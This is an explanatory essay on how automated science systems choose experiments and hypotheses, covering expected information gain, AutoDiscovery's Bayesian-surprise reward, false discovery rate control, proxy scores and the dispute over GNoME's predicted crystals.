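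The second row of the table concerns how good a decision is, while the formula measures information in bits. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* therefore calls information gain an intermediate objective. An experiment may distinguish two explanations that call for the same remedy and so not affect what the chemist does next, while an experiment that yields less information may still change the decision.

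The information an experiment is expected to give also does not depend on how much the answer matters. Suppose a drug has a 5% chance of being toxic. A perfect test for toxicity would give 0.29 bits on average. If the drug's crystals are equally likely to be white or yellow, a perfect test of their colour would give a full bit, so a program that maximised expected information about both questions would test the colour first.

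The experimenter can avoid this by choosing $\theta$ more carefully. Rainforth and colleagues allow for nuisance parameters, which are quantities that the model needs but that nobody wants to learn about. If crystal colour is one of these, a test of colour is scored only on what it reveals about toxicity. But the formula doesn't determine which quantities are nuisances, so somebody has to decide what matters before the program can calculate the expected information.

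### The cost of the calculation

The heating test has two possible outcomes, so the expected gain takes a few lines of arithmetic. Most experiments return a continuous reading or many readings at once. Programs then often use an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid\theta,\xi)-\log p(y\mid\xi)\big]$$

The last term is the probability of the outcome averaged over every possible $\theta$, and it rarely has a simple expression. The standard method simulates $N$ outcomes and, for each one, draws $M$ more values of $\theta$ to estimate that average. The cost is $C=NM$ evaluations of the likelihood. Rainforth and colleagues give the mean squared error as roughly

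$$\frac{a}{N}+\frac{b}{M^2}$$

for constants $a$ and $b$. The best balance makes $M$ grow with $\sqrt N$, and the squared error then shrinks as $C^{-2/3}$. The typical error is the square root of that, $C^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much computation. *Multimodal Information Gain in Bayesian Design of Experiments* (2021) gives the same cubic growth in cost.

Newer methods need less computation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, combining many rough estimates with a few precise corrections makes the computation grow only with the inverse square of the error, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times the computation. Either figure is for evaluating a single design, and the program still has to find the best of all the possible designs.

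### When the truth is not on the list

More computation does not help if every explanation on the list is wrong. Suppose the real problem is a bad contact between the electrolyte sample and the electrode. Heating also improves the contact, while the additive seldom raises the reading because the contact limits the current.

| Explanation | Heating raises the reading | The additive raises the reading |
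|---|---|---|
| Grain boundaries (listed) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Impurity (listed) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bad contact (true but not listed) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A program given only the first two explanations will choose the heating test every time. Each rise multiplies the odds in favour of grain boundaries by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. After nine rises and one failure, the odds are $9^8$ to one, or about 43 million to one, in favour of a false explanation. Trying the additive would probably expose the mistake, but the two explanations predict the same result for it, so its expected gain stays at zero however many heating results the program collects.

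If the chemist had given bad contact a probability of 10% at the start, the same ten results would have raised it to about 18%. The additive test would then be expected to give about a third of a bit of information, and another heating test almost none. The method would therefore correctly choose the additive test, once someone had thought of bad contact as a possibility.

Rainforth and colleagues accept that the method works only as well as its model matches reality, and say that rules of thumb can be better when nobody can build an accurate model. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* adds that growing confidence in one explanation needs an outside check if all the explanations being considered might be wrong.

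### Two AI scientists and a hidden peak

*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested whether AI scientists run into this problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find an equation linking a measurement $y$ to three inputs. The measurement rose and levelled off with $x_1$, declined smoothly with $x_2$ and did not depend on $x_3$. A narrow peak, covering 7% of the range of $x_2$, interrupted the decline. Its height was 31 times the measurement noise.

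Each agent attempted the same 32 versions of the problem, with the peak in different places. None of the four starting measurements fell inside it. In each of 12 rounds, the agent could propose up to three equations and chose two new conditions to measure. A program ranked the equations by the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC}=\chi^2+k\ln N$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how badly the equation fits, $k$ is its number of adjustable parameters and $N$ is the number of measurements. Lower is better. A peak needs a height, a centre and a width, so with 20 measurements it adds about 9 to the score. Until somebody measures inside the peak, those parameters bring no better fit to pay for the penalty.

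The leading equations were therefore smooth curves. Their predictions agreed at the peak and differed mostly near $x_2=0$, so an agent that measured where the predictions differed would keep returning to that end of the range.

| Search method | Measured inside the peak | Found the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Random values of $x_2$ | 82% (calculated) | Fits no equations |
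| Midpoint of the widest gap in $x_2$ | 32 of 32 | Fits no equations |

GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreement between the leading equations more closely than Sonnet 5.5 did. At the conditions it chose, the equations typically disagreed by 92% of the largest disagreement anywhere, compared with 48% for Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1-Sol took 70% of its measurements at two values of $x_2$. But even the largest disagreement was usually small, with a median of 0.68 times the noise in a single measurement. If two equations were equally likely and differed by that amount, one measurement would be expected to give about 0.08 bits of information. That is very little, but a program that considered only the smooth curves would still measure there rather than where the curves agreed.

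Measuring inside the peak did not guarantee a solution either. Cang ran 32 more trials with Sonnet 5.5, and the model measured inside the peak at least once in 32 of the 64 total trials. It solved all ten trials in which it measured three or more positions there, but only one of the other 22. Timing also mattered. Sonnet 5.5 solved nine of the 11 trials in which a strong signal, at least ten times the noise, appeared by round nine, but none of the eight in which the first strong signal came later.

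Cang recommends spreading early measurements across wide gaps and then concentrating on anything unexpected. Its evidence is one artificial problem, built so that smooth curves would hide the answer, and the gap-filling method was given the input to search in advance. Neither agent could run code or calculate information gain, so the experiment tests the agents' own choices, not the formal method. Still, it shows that a search guided by a list of simple equations can do worse than one with no equations. A Gaussian process would be less prone to this mistake, because its uncertainty grows with distance from the data and would draw measurements into the gap. But it would give the chemist a prediction instead of a law, so someone would still have to find the equation.

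### Keeping a record of what is missing

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, try to reward progress beyond the current list. Their system, EpiCompass, makes a research agent keep a tree of its hypotheses. The tree records how strongly the agent believes each hypothesis and which observations support it, conflict with it or have no bearing on it. The system also records unexplained results and untried directions.

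Yu and colleagues define "epistemic gain" as the sum of two parts:

$$G_{\text{epi}}=G_{\text{belief}}+G_{\text{exploration}}$$

EpiCompass considers two kinds of progress: better-founded beliefs about existing hypotheses, and progress outside the list of hypotheses, such as noticing a gap in the explanation or narrowing down what could fill it. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, EpiCompass generates four candidates, and the language model picks the one it judges most promising for both kinds of progress. Before accepting a final answer, EpiCompass shows the agent the whole tree, and the agent can revise the answer, run more experiments or confirm it.

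The language model judges epistemic gain qualitatively, so the plus sign does not stand for numerical addition. This lets the model credit a direction that no listed hypothesis covers, which expected information gain cannot do, but the objective is only as good as the model's judgment.

The researchers compared EpiCompass with three simpler methods on simulated problems where the agent designs its own experiments. The agent tries to identify altered laws of physics in NewtonBench and the rate laws of enzyme reactions in ActiveSciBench-Chem. The table gives the percentage of laws each method identified correctly.

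| Language model | NewtonBench, best simpler method | NewtonBench, EpiCompass | Chemistry, best simpler method | Chemistry, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 53.7 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 44.2 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 67.0 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 85.2 |

A third benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, scores an agent's predictions and its written explanation separately. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, EpiCompass reduced the error in predicted motion from a plain agent's 0.121 to 0.012, but its explanation score was slightly lower, at 0.506 compared with 0.539.

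EpiCompass does more to help agents judge the hypotheses they have than to find new ones. Yu and colleagues examined 243 runs on NewtonBench with the smallest Gemini model they used. With EpiCompass, the share of runs in which an agent kept a belief despite recognising contrary evidence fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, and the share with claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. The share in which agents failed to explore widely enough fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, or from about 41 runs to 36, which could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that recording a gap may not be enough to produce a good idea for filling it.

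Some laboratories have used programs to add hypotheses as well as test them. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (Kalinin, 2026) describes two studies of how electrically polarised regions grow in thin films. In the first, Liu and colleagues gave an automated microscope several physical models, and its measurements best supported one in which the regions' growth is controlled by the speed of their walls. In the second, Slautin and colleagues instead used a program to generate equations from sparse measurements and a language model to rank them by physical plausibility, which led to a new growth law for a different film.

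### From a distant aim to the next measurement

A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, needs a reward for its next step, but the goal that motivates the research may be decades away. Sergei Kalinin and Mahshid Ahmadi describe this gap in a section of *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025). They start from limiting climate change, which requires solar energy, which requires cheap and stable materials for solar cells. One candidate is a group of crystals called hybrid perovskites. Each step gives a reason for the next, but none provides a way to judge whether an instrument's last measurement was a success.

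A single measurement can provide several rewards. A program could use one X-ray pattern to calculate the spacing of the atoms, the degree of disorder or the presence of an impurity, and optimising each would lead to different experiments. Kalinin and Ahmadi call a reward "weak" if too many candidates score well on it, and "mis-aligned" if it differs from the property people want. For example, low free energy tends to indicate a stable material, but some materials with higher free energy also last.

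They describe short-term rewards that could guide experiments as the "missing link" between machine learning and its practical uses. They suggest that language models could search the literature for connections between experimental results and long-term aims, that researchers could study the economic effects of past publications, and that laboratories could survey many experts. They do not test any of these proposals. Studying past publications would also reveal little about the value of a result unlike any before it.

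Kalinin's microscopy study is an example of designing such rewards. The microscope can take an image of a small area or record a spectrum, which shows how much energy electrons lose as they pass through the sample. The response of interest is the total signal within a fixed energy band. A controller with limited time decides what to do next. Kalinin simulated its choices using images and spectra from an earlier experiment, so the results could be scored against the complete map of responses, which was hidden from the controller.

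The study treats finding a strong response and learning how structure affects the response as separate objectives. For the first, if $b_t$ is the strongest response measured so far, the reward is

$$r_t=\frac{b_{t+1}-b_t}{s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is a fixed scale taken from the first measurements. The rewards add up to the total improvement over the campaign, so the controller cannot raise its total without finding a stronger response.

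The second objective is harder to reward. The controller cannot know its prediction error at places it has not measured. Setting aside some spectra to test the predictions would use up microscope time, and the controller might learn to do well only on that small set. Kalinin instead uses the model's own uncertainty $U_t$, averaged over 32 fixed images:

$$r_t=\omega(N_t)\,[U_t-U_{t+1}],\qquad \omega(N)=\frac{N}{N+N_0}$$

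Because the images are fixed, the controller cannot reduce its average uncertainty by dropping the difficult ones. $N_t$ is the number of spectra recorded so far. The weight $\omega$ starts low because a model trained on a few spectra gives unreliable estimates. Kalinin sets $N_0$ based on how quickly the model's error falls with more data.

Because of the weight, these rewards do not add up to the total fall in uncertainty. Suppose $N_0$ is 20. If uncertainty rises by 0.1 after five spectra, the controller loses 0.02 in reward. If uncertainty falls back by 0.1 after 60 spectra, the controller gains 0.075. Its total reward is then positive, although its uncertainty is back where it began. Kalinin notes that the weighting is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and reports the reward, the final uncertainty and the actual prediction error separately.

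These rewards come after a measurement, whereas the program calculates the acquisition score beforehand to choose where to measure. The score uses the predicted response for the first objective and the model's uncertainty for the second. Taking an image earns no immediate reward, so the controller has to learn that an image can lead to a more useful spectrum later.

Kalinin tested three kinds of predictive model and compared their falling uncertainty with their errors. For two of them, a fall in uncertainty after one step had little connection with a fall in error. For the third, a neural network, the connection was negative, so its uncertainty could fall while its predictions got worse. When the controller rewarded a model for reducing uncertainty, a rising reward was therefore not evidence that the model was learning. Measuring uncertain places may still have helped over a longer period,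 as one of the models rewarded this way was especially good at finding the strongest response.

Simple rules for choosing measurements also remained competitive with the trained controller, which used image sizes and scan times close to the average of those available. All the campaigns used data from one small specimen, with assumed costs for each action, so they provide little evidence about which model or rule would work best on another microscope.

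In a second simulation, the microscope drifted, so a spectrum might come from a different place than the image taken before it. The controller could stop to correct for the drift. Regular corrections made the positions much more accurate but left time for fewer spectra. The best scan speed depended on which of the two objectives the scientist had chosen. Fast, blurry images usually helped the controller find strong responses sooner, because it could record more spectra, while slower images sometimes gave better predictions.

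## Using surprise to decide which hypotheses to test

Kalinin's microscope controller chose where to measure only after a scientist had chosen the response to study. A system for open-ended search isn't told what to study. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates its own hypotheses from a dataset and a description of it, with a limit on how many it can test. Its objective is Bayesian surprise, defined by how much a result changes a language model's beliefs. Expected information gain is estimated before an experiment, whereas AutoDiscovery measures surprise after the result and uses it to decide where to search next.

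Every experiment in AutoDiscovery is a new analysis of existing data, and several language-model agents divide the work. One plans the analysis, another states a hypothesis that predicts its result, and a third writes the code. Others interpret the output and check that the analysis followed the plan.

### Turning answers into beliefs

The program asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers, $k_{\text{prior}}$. It then runs the analysis, shows the model the results, asks $n$ more times and counts the "true" answers again, $k_{\text{post}}$. With GPT-4o, $n$ was 30, and the program used a setting that lets the answers vary.

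A Beta distribution turns these counts into a belief about how likely the data are to support the hypothesis. $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it gets narrower as the two numbers grow. The program starts from $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats every value as equally likely. Each "true" adds 1 to the first number, and each "false" adds 1 to the second:

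$$\text{before: }\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}},\;1+n-k_{\text{prior}})$$

$$\text{after: }\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}}+k_{\text{post}},\;1+2n-k_{\text{prior}}-k_{\text{post}})$$

The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\int_0^1 p_{\text{after}}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{before}}(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

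The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A result counts as a "surprisal" only if the mean belief also crosses 0.5, meaning the model switches between leaning true and leaning false. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are "true" before the analysis and 9 of 10 are "true" afterwards. The belief moves from Beta(3, 9) to Beta(12, 10), and its mean crosses 0.5. The table compares this case with two others.

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Surprise (nats) | Counts? |
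|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 4.7 | No |

The search used only the last column, as a reward of 1 or 0. The third case has the largest surprise but gets a reward of 0, because the model's mean started so low that it ends just below 0.5. A revision in February 2026 fixed this by rewarding the size of the change in the mean, which is 0.30, 0.13 and 0.37 in the three cases. It also replaced true or false with five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

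The method adds the two sets of answers together, even though the model has already seen the evidence when it gives the second set, because the second set alone may not reflect its prior belief. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, which GPT-4o believed at 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, about what you would expect with no prior belief. Combining both sets gave 0.74. But the formula weighs evidence by the number of answers and ignores the quality of the data, so nine "true" answers about a survey of 80 people move the belief exactly as far as nine about a trial with 80,000.

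### Following up a surprise

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To generate a new one, it shows the language model an earlier hypothesis and the chain of results that led to it. It chooses which branch to extend by calculating, for each hypothesis $H$,

$$\frac{\text{surprisals in } H\text{'s branch}}{N(H)}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}}$$

where $N$ counts visits to a branch. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, and the second, weighted by the constant $C$, is a bonus for neglected branches like the one in TTT-Discover. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the parent has had 25 visits. A branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.97, while one with no surprises in 2 visits scores 1.79, so the search tries the second branch again before giving up on it.

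### Why reward surprise?

Agarwal and colleagues considered two other objectives: diversity, and a language model's judgment of which hypotheses are interesting. They thought diversity was insufficient because the space of possible hypotheses is enormous and most of it may contain nothing worth finding. They also pointed out that scientists often disagree when they review each other's work, so a model that imitates their judgments has no clear standard to follow. Surprise, by contrast, has an exact definition and depends on a test result.

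Majumder and Agarwal (2025), in *AutoDS*, say they also chose surprise because the improbability of a hypothesis often predicts its scientific impact. The finding comes from a 2023 paper by Feng Shi and James Evans, who linked impact to surprising combinations of research contents and contexts. It supports the choice only indirectly, because Shi and Evans studied published research, which had already passed some scrutiny, while AutoDiscovery rewards results that nobody has checked.

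### The noisy TV problem

Earlier programs that learned by exploring often used a curiosity reward based on prediction error, much like CURIO's bonus. An agent in a maze, for example, would get more reward for going where it could not predict what it would see next. The standard objection is called the noisy TV problem. If a television in the maze shows random static, the agent can never predict the next frame, so it gets the most reward by standing in front of the screen forever.

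Rewarding changes in belief stops an agent from being drawn to random noise such as static. Suppose an observer starts with a Beta(1, 1) belief about a fair coin's chance of landing heads. The first flip changes that belief by 0.19 nats. After 50 heads and 50 tails, one more flip changes it by only 0.005 nats. The flip is still just as unpredictable, so a reward for unpredictability, $-\ln p$, would still be 0.69 nats each time.

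This protection depends on the observer remembering the earlier flips and on there being only one coin. AutoDiscovery met neither condition. It asked the model about each hypothesis without including the results of earlier tests, so a slightly reworded version of an old surprise could earn the reward again. A noisy dataset also contains an almost endless supply of accidental patterns, each of which provides a new hypothesis and a new belief to overturn.

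*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson et al., 2026) measured how the model's missing memory of earlier findings affected the number of hypotheses that counted as surprising. In runs of 200 hypotheses, about 85 counted as surprising. When the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief, the number fell by 32, or 37%. Human experts judged that earlier findings were relevant to 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

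Putting the corrected surprise into the reward barely changed the number of new surprises the search found, because the reward only influenced which branch the search entered. The program then picked at random among the hypotheses queued there. Changing how it picks did help. The new version skips hypotheses that earlier findings already make much more or less believable, removes duplicates, and favours candidates unlike those already tested. It found 31% more of the corrected surprises in runs of 500. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may also skip old hypotheses that deserve a second look when better evidence arrives.

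### Whom the findings surprised

The original evaluation used 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per run. The competing methods used the same agents and reward but searched differently. One generated every hypothesis independently, one followed a single chain, and two used simpler kinds of tree search. AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprisals than these methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. When o4-mini, a reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o, AutoDiscovery did no better than a greedy search that always extended the most successful branch. These results show that the search is good at finding what surprises its own language model, but they don't show whether that is the right thing to look for.

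To study that question, Agarwal and colleagues ran the same tree search with four different rewards on four datasets and pooled 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses. Three people rated each one. The raters, recruited through the survey company Prolific, had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field. They reported how familiar they were with the dataset, then used sliders to rate whether they believed each hypothesis, whether knowing the answer would be useful, and whether it was interesting.

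| Reward used in the search | Surprising to raters | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if it is surprised | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if it is interested | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Two-thirds of the findings that AutoDiscovery picked out also surprised the raters, a far higher share than with any other reward. Measuring the change in the model's belief worked much better than asking it whether it was surprised. But the raters were experts only in a loose sense, since their degrees could be in any of several broad fields and they spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Those who called themselves highly familiar with the data were surprised 62% of the time. The survey asked what raters believed, so they were presumably counted as surprised when their belief disagreed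 with the system's result. If so, a wrong result would count as surprising to raters who knew the right answer.

The other two columns, interest and usefulness, hardly vary. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both are too vague to serve as rewards. The findings from searching for surprise also seem to have been no more interesting or useful than those from the alternatives, at least to these raters.

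### Surprising to whom, and for what reason

A result can count as surprising because the model knows little about the subject. Ai2 co-developed the system, and its announcement of a public version, *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), gives an example from a search of breast cancer data. The search found that tumours with a common mutation in the gene PIK3CA had mutations in the gene TP53 less often than chance would predict, and the model's belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. A starting belief of 0.50 may reflect balanced evidence or no knowledge, and under the original rule any movement away from exactly 0.50 counted as a surprisal. The February revision lets the model answer "cannot comment", so that ignorance gives a wider curve than balanced evidence does, though a specialist could still find the breast cancer result familiar.

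A result can also be surprising because the analysis was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 analyses of one dataset and judged that 98% of the programs had carried out their plans faithfully, but a program can faithfully carry out a bad plan. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built 425 tasks in which an agent must both choose and run a statistical test. One task was to determine whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher share of cancer cells. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme data points, fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a highly significant link that those points had created. A rank-based test showed no significant link. Miao and colleagues then trained a smaller model with rewards based mainly on how close its p-value came to the correct one, and it outperformed GPT-5.4 on these tasks.

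### Many tests on one dataset

Even a correct test sometimes gives a false alarm. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Scientists often accept an effect when the p-value is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests will pass when there is no real effect. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) gives the example of a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If all of them are false, about 100 will still pass.

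Rewarding surprise makes this worse, because the positive results that most contradict a good model's predictions are the most likely to be flukes. Suppose a well-informed model assigns each of 1,000 hypotheses a 5% chance of being true, and 50 of them are true. A test that detects 80% of real effects and wrongly passes 5% of false hypotheses would pass 40 true ones and about 48 false ones, so more than half the positive results would be wrong. If the model had correctly assigned each hypothesis a 50% chance, the same test would pass 400 true ones and 25 false ones, and only about 6% of the positive results would be wrong.

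Surprises that shift the model from belief to disbelief can also be misleading. They were more common than the reverse in AutoDiscovery's runs. A small dataset can easily fail to show an effect that exists, and the model may then shift away from a correct belief.

Statisticians have methods for limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Most automated searches need an "online" method, because they test hypotheses one after another without knowing what will come later. Sargsyan uses one called LORD, which treats tolerance for error as a budget. The p-value of test number $t$ must be no higher than

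$$\alpha_t=\gamma_t W_0+(\alpha-W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, $W_0$ is the starting budget, and $\tau_1,\tau_2,\dots$ are the positions of the tests that led to discoveries. The weights $\gamma$ sum to 1 and shrink over time, so the threshold falls during a run of failures and rises after a success. With a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005, the first threshold is 0.00027. If the first test succeeds, the second threshold is 0.00247, so a p-value of 0.048 fails even though it would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. In Sargsyan's simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the findings were false with a fixed threshold of 0.05, compared with about 1% with LORD.

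The guarantee requires valid tests, and the p-values of false hypotheses must be independent of the others. AutoDiscovery tests every hypothesis on the same data and chooses later ones based on earlier results. Its reward also depends on a model's stated belief, so there is no threshold to adjust. Sargsyan sets aside separate data for testing each hypothesis, but a table of 80 patients is too small to divide into 500 useful parts. The problem extends beyond AutoDiscovery. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) compares several language-model methods for discovering how other models behave, and finds that they accept hypotheses based on raw rates or an agent's judgment, without a statistical test.

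### What people found when they checked

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes a University of Washington project in spring 2026 in which ten teams of students used AutoDiscovery for several weeks and checked its output. One team found a correlation suggesting that routine tests for monitoring lithium batteries may themselves wear the batteries out, though only a controlled experiment could confirm this. Another team, working with six million polymer simulations, found an apparent exception to an old rule about how two methods of estimating an atom's charge differ, and could not find an explanation in the literature. A third team wanted to know where to insert a light-sensitive segment into a protein. AutoDiscovery's best hypothesis agreed with all the designs the team had tested in the laboratory and with a long-established principle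 of protein binding.

The fourth team gave the system 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half the hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing, while a dataset of real reactor measurements produced about 15 possible leads. The students blamed the simulated data, because the model's expectations come from the real world. That can't be the whole explanation, since the polymer data were simulated too. The four projects are examples of what can happen, but Ai2 develops the system and chose them as representative, so they don't show how often such results occur.

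*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested whether systems could find 351 causes hidden in 15 large simulated datasets without being told which variables to examine. Only 21% of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses were correct, and it recovered 38% of the causes. Claude Code, a general coding agent, recovered about the same share, but 31% of its hypotheses were correct. For HypAgent, the paper's own system, 47% of hypotheses were correct, and it recovered 51% of the causes. After each discovery, HypAgent subtracts whatever that discovery explains and searches what is left. The paper suggests that AutoDiscovery may have done worse because an unexpected correlation can attract more of its search than a real but unsurprising cause. The scoring was strict, since a hypothesis had to state the size of an effect to within 10%, and simulated data may put a system that relies on real-world expectations at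 a disadvantage.

A finding can also be surprising and true but not useful. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer* (Majumder, Linak and colleagues), AutoDiscovery searched the records of 1,097 breast cancer patients. It tested 100 hypotheses at about 19 cents each. The results raised its confidence in 27 of them. The researchers judged none clinically useful. A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short comments on the results, which the system used in a second run of 500 hypotheses.

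The second run produced 13 hypotheses with large rises in belief. The third on the list was that immune-checkpoint genes are more active in lobular tumours, a less common type, than in ductal tumours. These genes are linked to a kind of immunotherapy, and several trials of it had excluded lobular cancer. The researchers checked the claim in a second group of patients, with 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours. They found the same difference, but it was small, and the p-values for the two genes were 0.034 and 0.032.

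They also examined tissue from 12 lobular tumours and found many more immune cells carrying the relevant marker than in healthy breast tissue. This supports the idea that lobular tumours attract an immune response, but it doesn't test the original hypothesis because there were no ductal tumours for comparison. Earlier studies had suggested the same, so the finding was less new to the field than to the model. The specialist's comments probably helped, although the second run was also five times as long. Majumder and colleagues lacked the resources to check every surprising hypothesis, and they expect some to be wrong.

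## Optimising stand-in measures, and revising them during the search

AutoDiscovery could test its hypotheses on existing data. A program that designs molecules or materials cannot, because nobody has made its candidates yet. Making and testing one may take weeks, and a search may consider thousands or millions, so designers score candidates with computed proxies. For example, Du and colleagues search for new antibiotics using neural networks trained on earlier laboratory screens to predict how well a molecule will stop bacteria from growing. They judge whether anyone could make the molecule by measuring its similarity to the nearest compound in part of a supplier's catalogue. Goodhart's law applies to these proxies, and a simple model shows how much it can harm a search.

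### How selection inflates a score

Let $V$ be a candidate's true value, $E$ the proxy's error and $P=V+E$ the score that the designer sees. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 1,000 draws from such a curve averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the best of 1,000 scores averages $3.24\times1.41$, or about 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score:

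$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid P=p]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,p=\frac p2$$

The winning candidate is therefore worth about 2.3. A designer who could see the true values would have picked one worth 3.2.

| Candidates | Best proxy score | True value of that candidate | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this case, a longer search still finds better candidates, although the proxy overstates their value by more. This improvement depends on the proxy's errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Real proxies can have heavy-tailed errors. For instance, a network trained on one family of molecules may be accurate within that family but make very large errors outside it.

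Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. The largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 38, while nearly all the true values lie between −3 and 3, so the candidate with the largest error usually ranks first. The top-ranked candidate's true value averages about 0.08, barely better than a random pick. With a million candidates, that average falls to about 0.003, so the longer search gives a worse result.

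An optimiser can do more damage than this because it doesn't sample at random. If some feature of a molecule raises the predicted score without raising the true value, a program that keeps rewriting its best candidates will tend to add more of that feature.

Laboratory tests can recover much of the loss when errors follow a bell curve. If the designer makes the ten highest-scoring candidates out of 1,000 and measures their true values, the best of the ten is worth about 3.0 on average. With the heavy-tailed errors, the ten are close to a random sample, and the best is worth less than 2.

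### The dispute over GNoME's crystals

Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that Google DeepMind's program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. According to a 2025 feature in Nature, GNoME learned to predict stability from earlier calculations using density functional theory, an approximate treatment of how electrons behave in a material. It then checked its most promising candidates with the same kind of calculation and learned from the results. In these calculations, a crystal is stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy.

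The calculations effectively assume a temperature of absolute zero, which matters most when a crystal contains similar elements. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, give the example of a predicted compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen. GNoME places terbium and samarium at separate, regular positions, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. At the temperatures used to make most inorganic compounds, the two would almost certainly mix at random, giving the same structure as a known compound.

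Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 on GNoME's stable list and matched all ten to known structures. They also noted that more than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Later work supports the point about ordering. According to Nature, Johannes Margraf and colleagues trained a model on experimentally determined crystals and predicted that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered in reality. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) calculated the energy needed to swap similar atoms. The median was 0.0001 electronvolts per atom for 23 GNoME crystals, compared with 0.036 for ten experimental ones. The 23 had already failed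 a plausibility rule, so they can't be used to estimate how common such low values are across GNoME's whole list.

*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found a related imbalance among four-element crystals. Of those that chemists have made, 23% contain three or more metals, compared with 81% of the GNoME crystals that the paper's model judged possible to make.

The way the search counted successes helps explain why this error became so common. The search listed a crystal if it was calculated to be stable and was not in the reference databases. An artificially ordered version of a known disordered compound can meet both criteria. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) says that leaving disordered compounds out of the reference databases systematically inflates apparent discovery rates.

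In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper. It said it had deliberately put different elements into known structures, and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Aykol (2024), in slides for Google DeepMind, puts the number at 736 and describes new chlorides that chemists made with help from GNoME's stability predictions.

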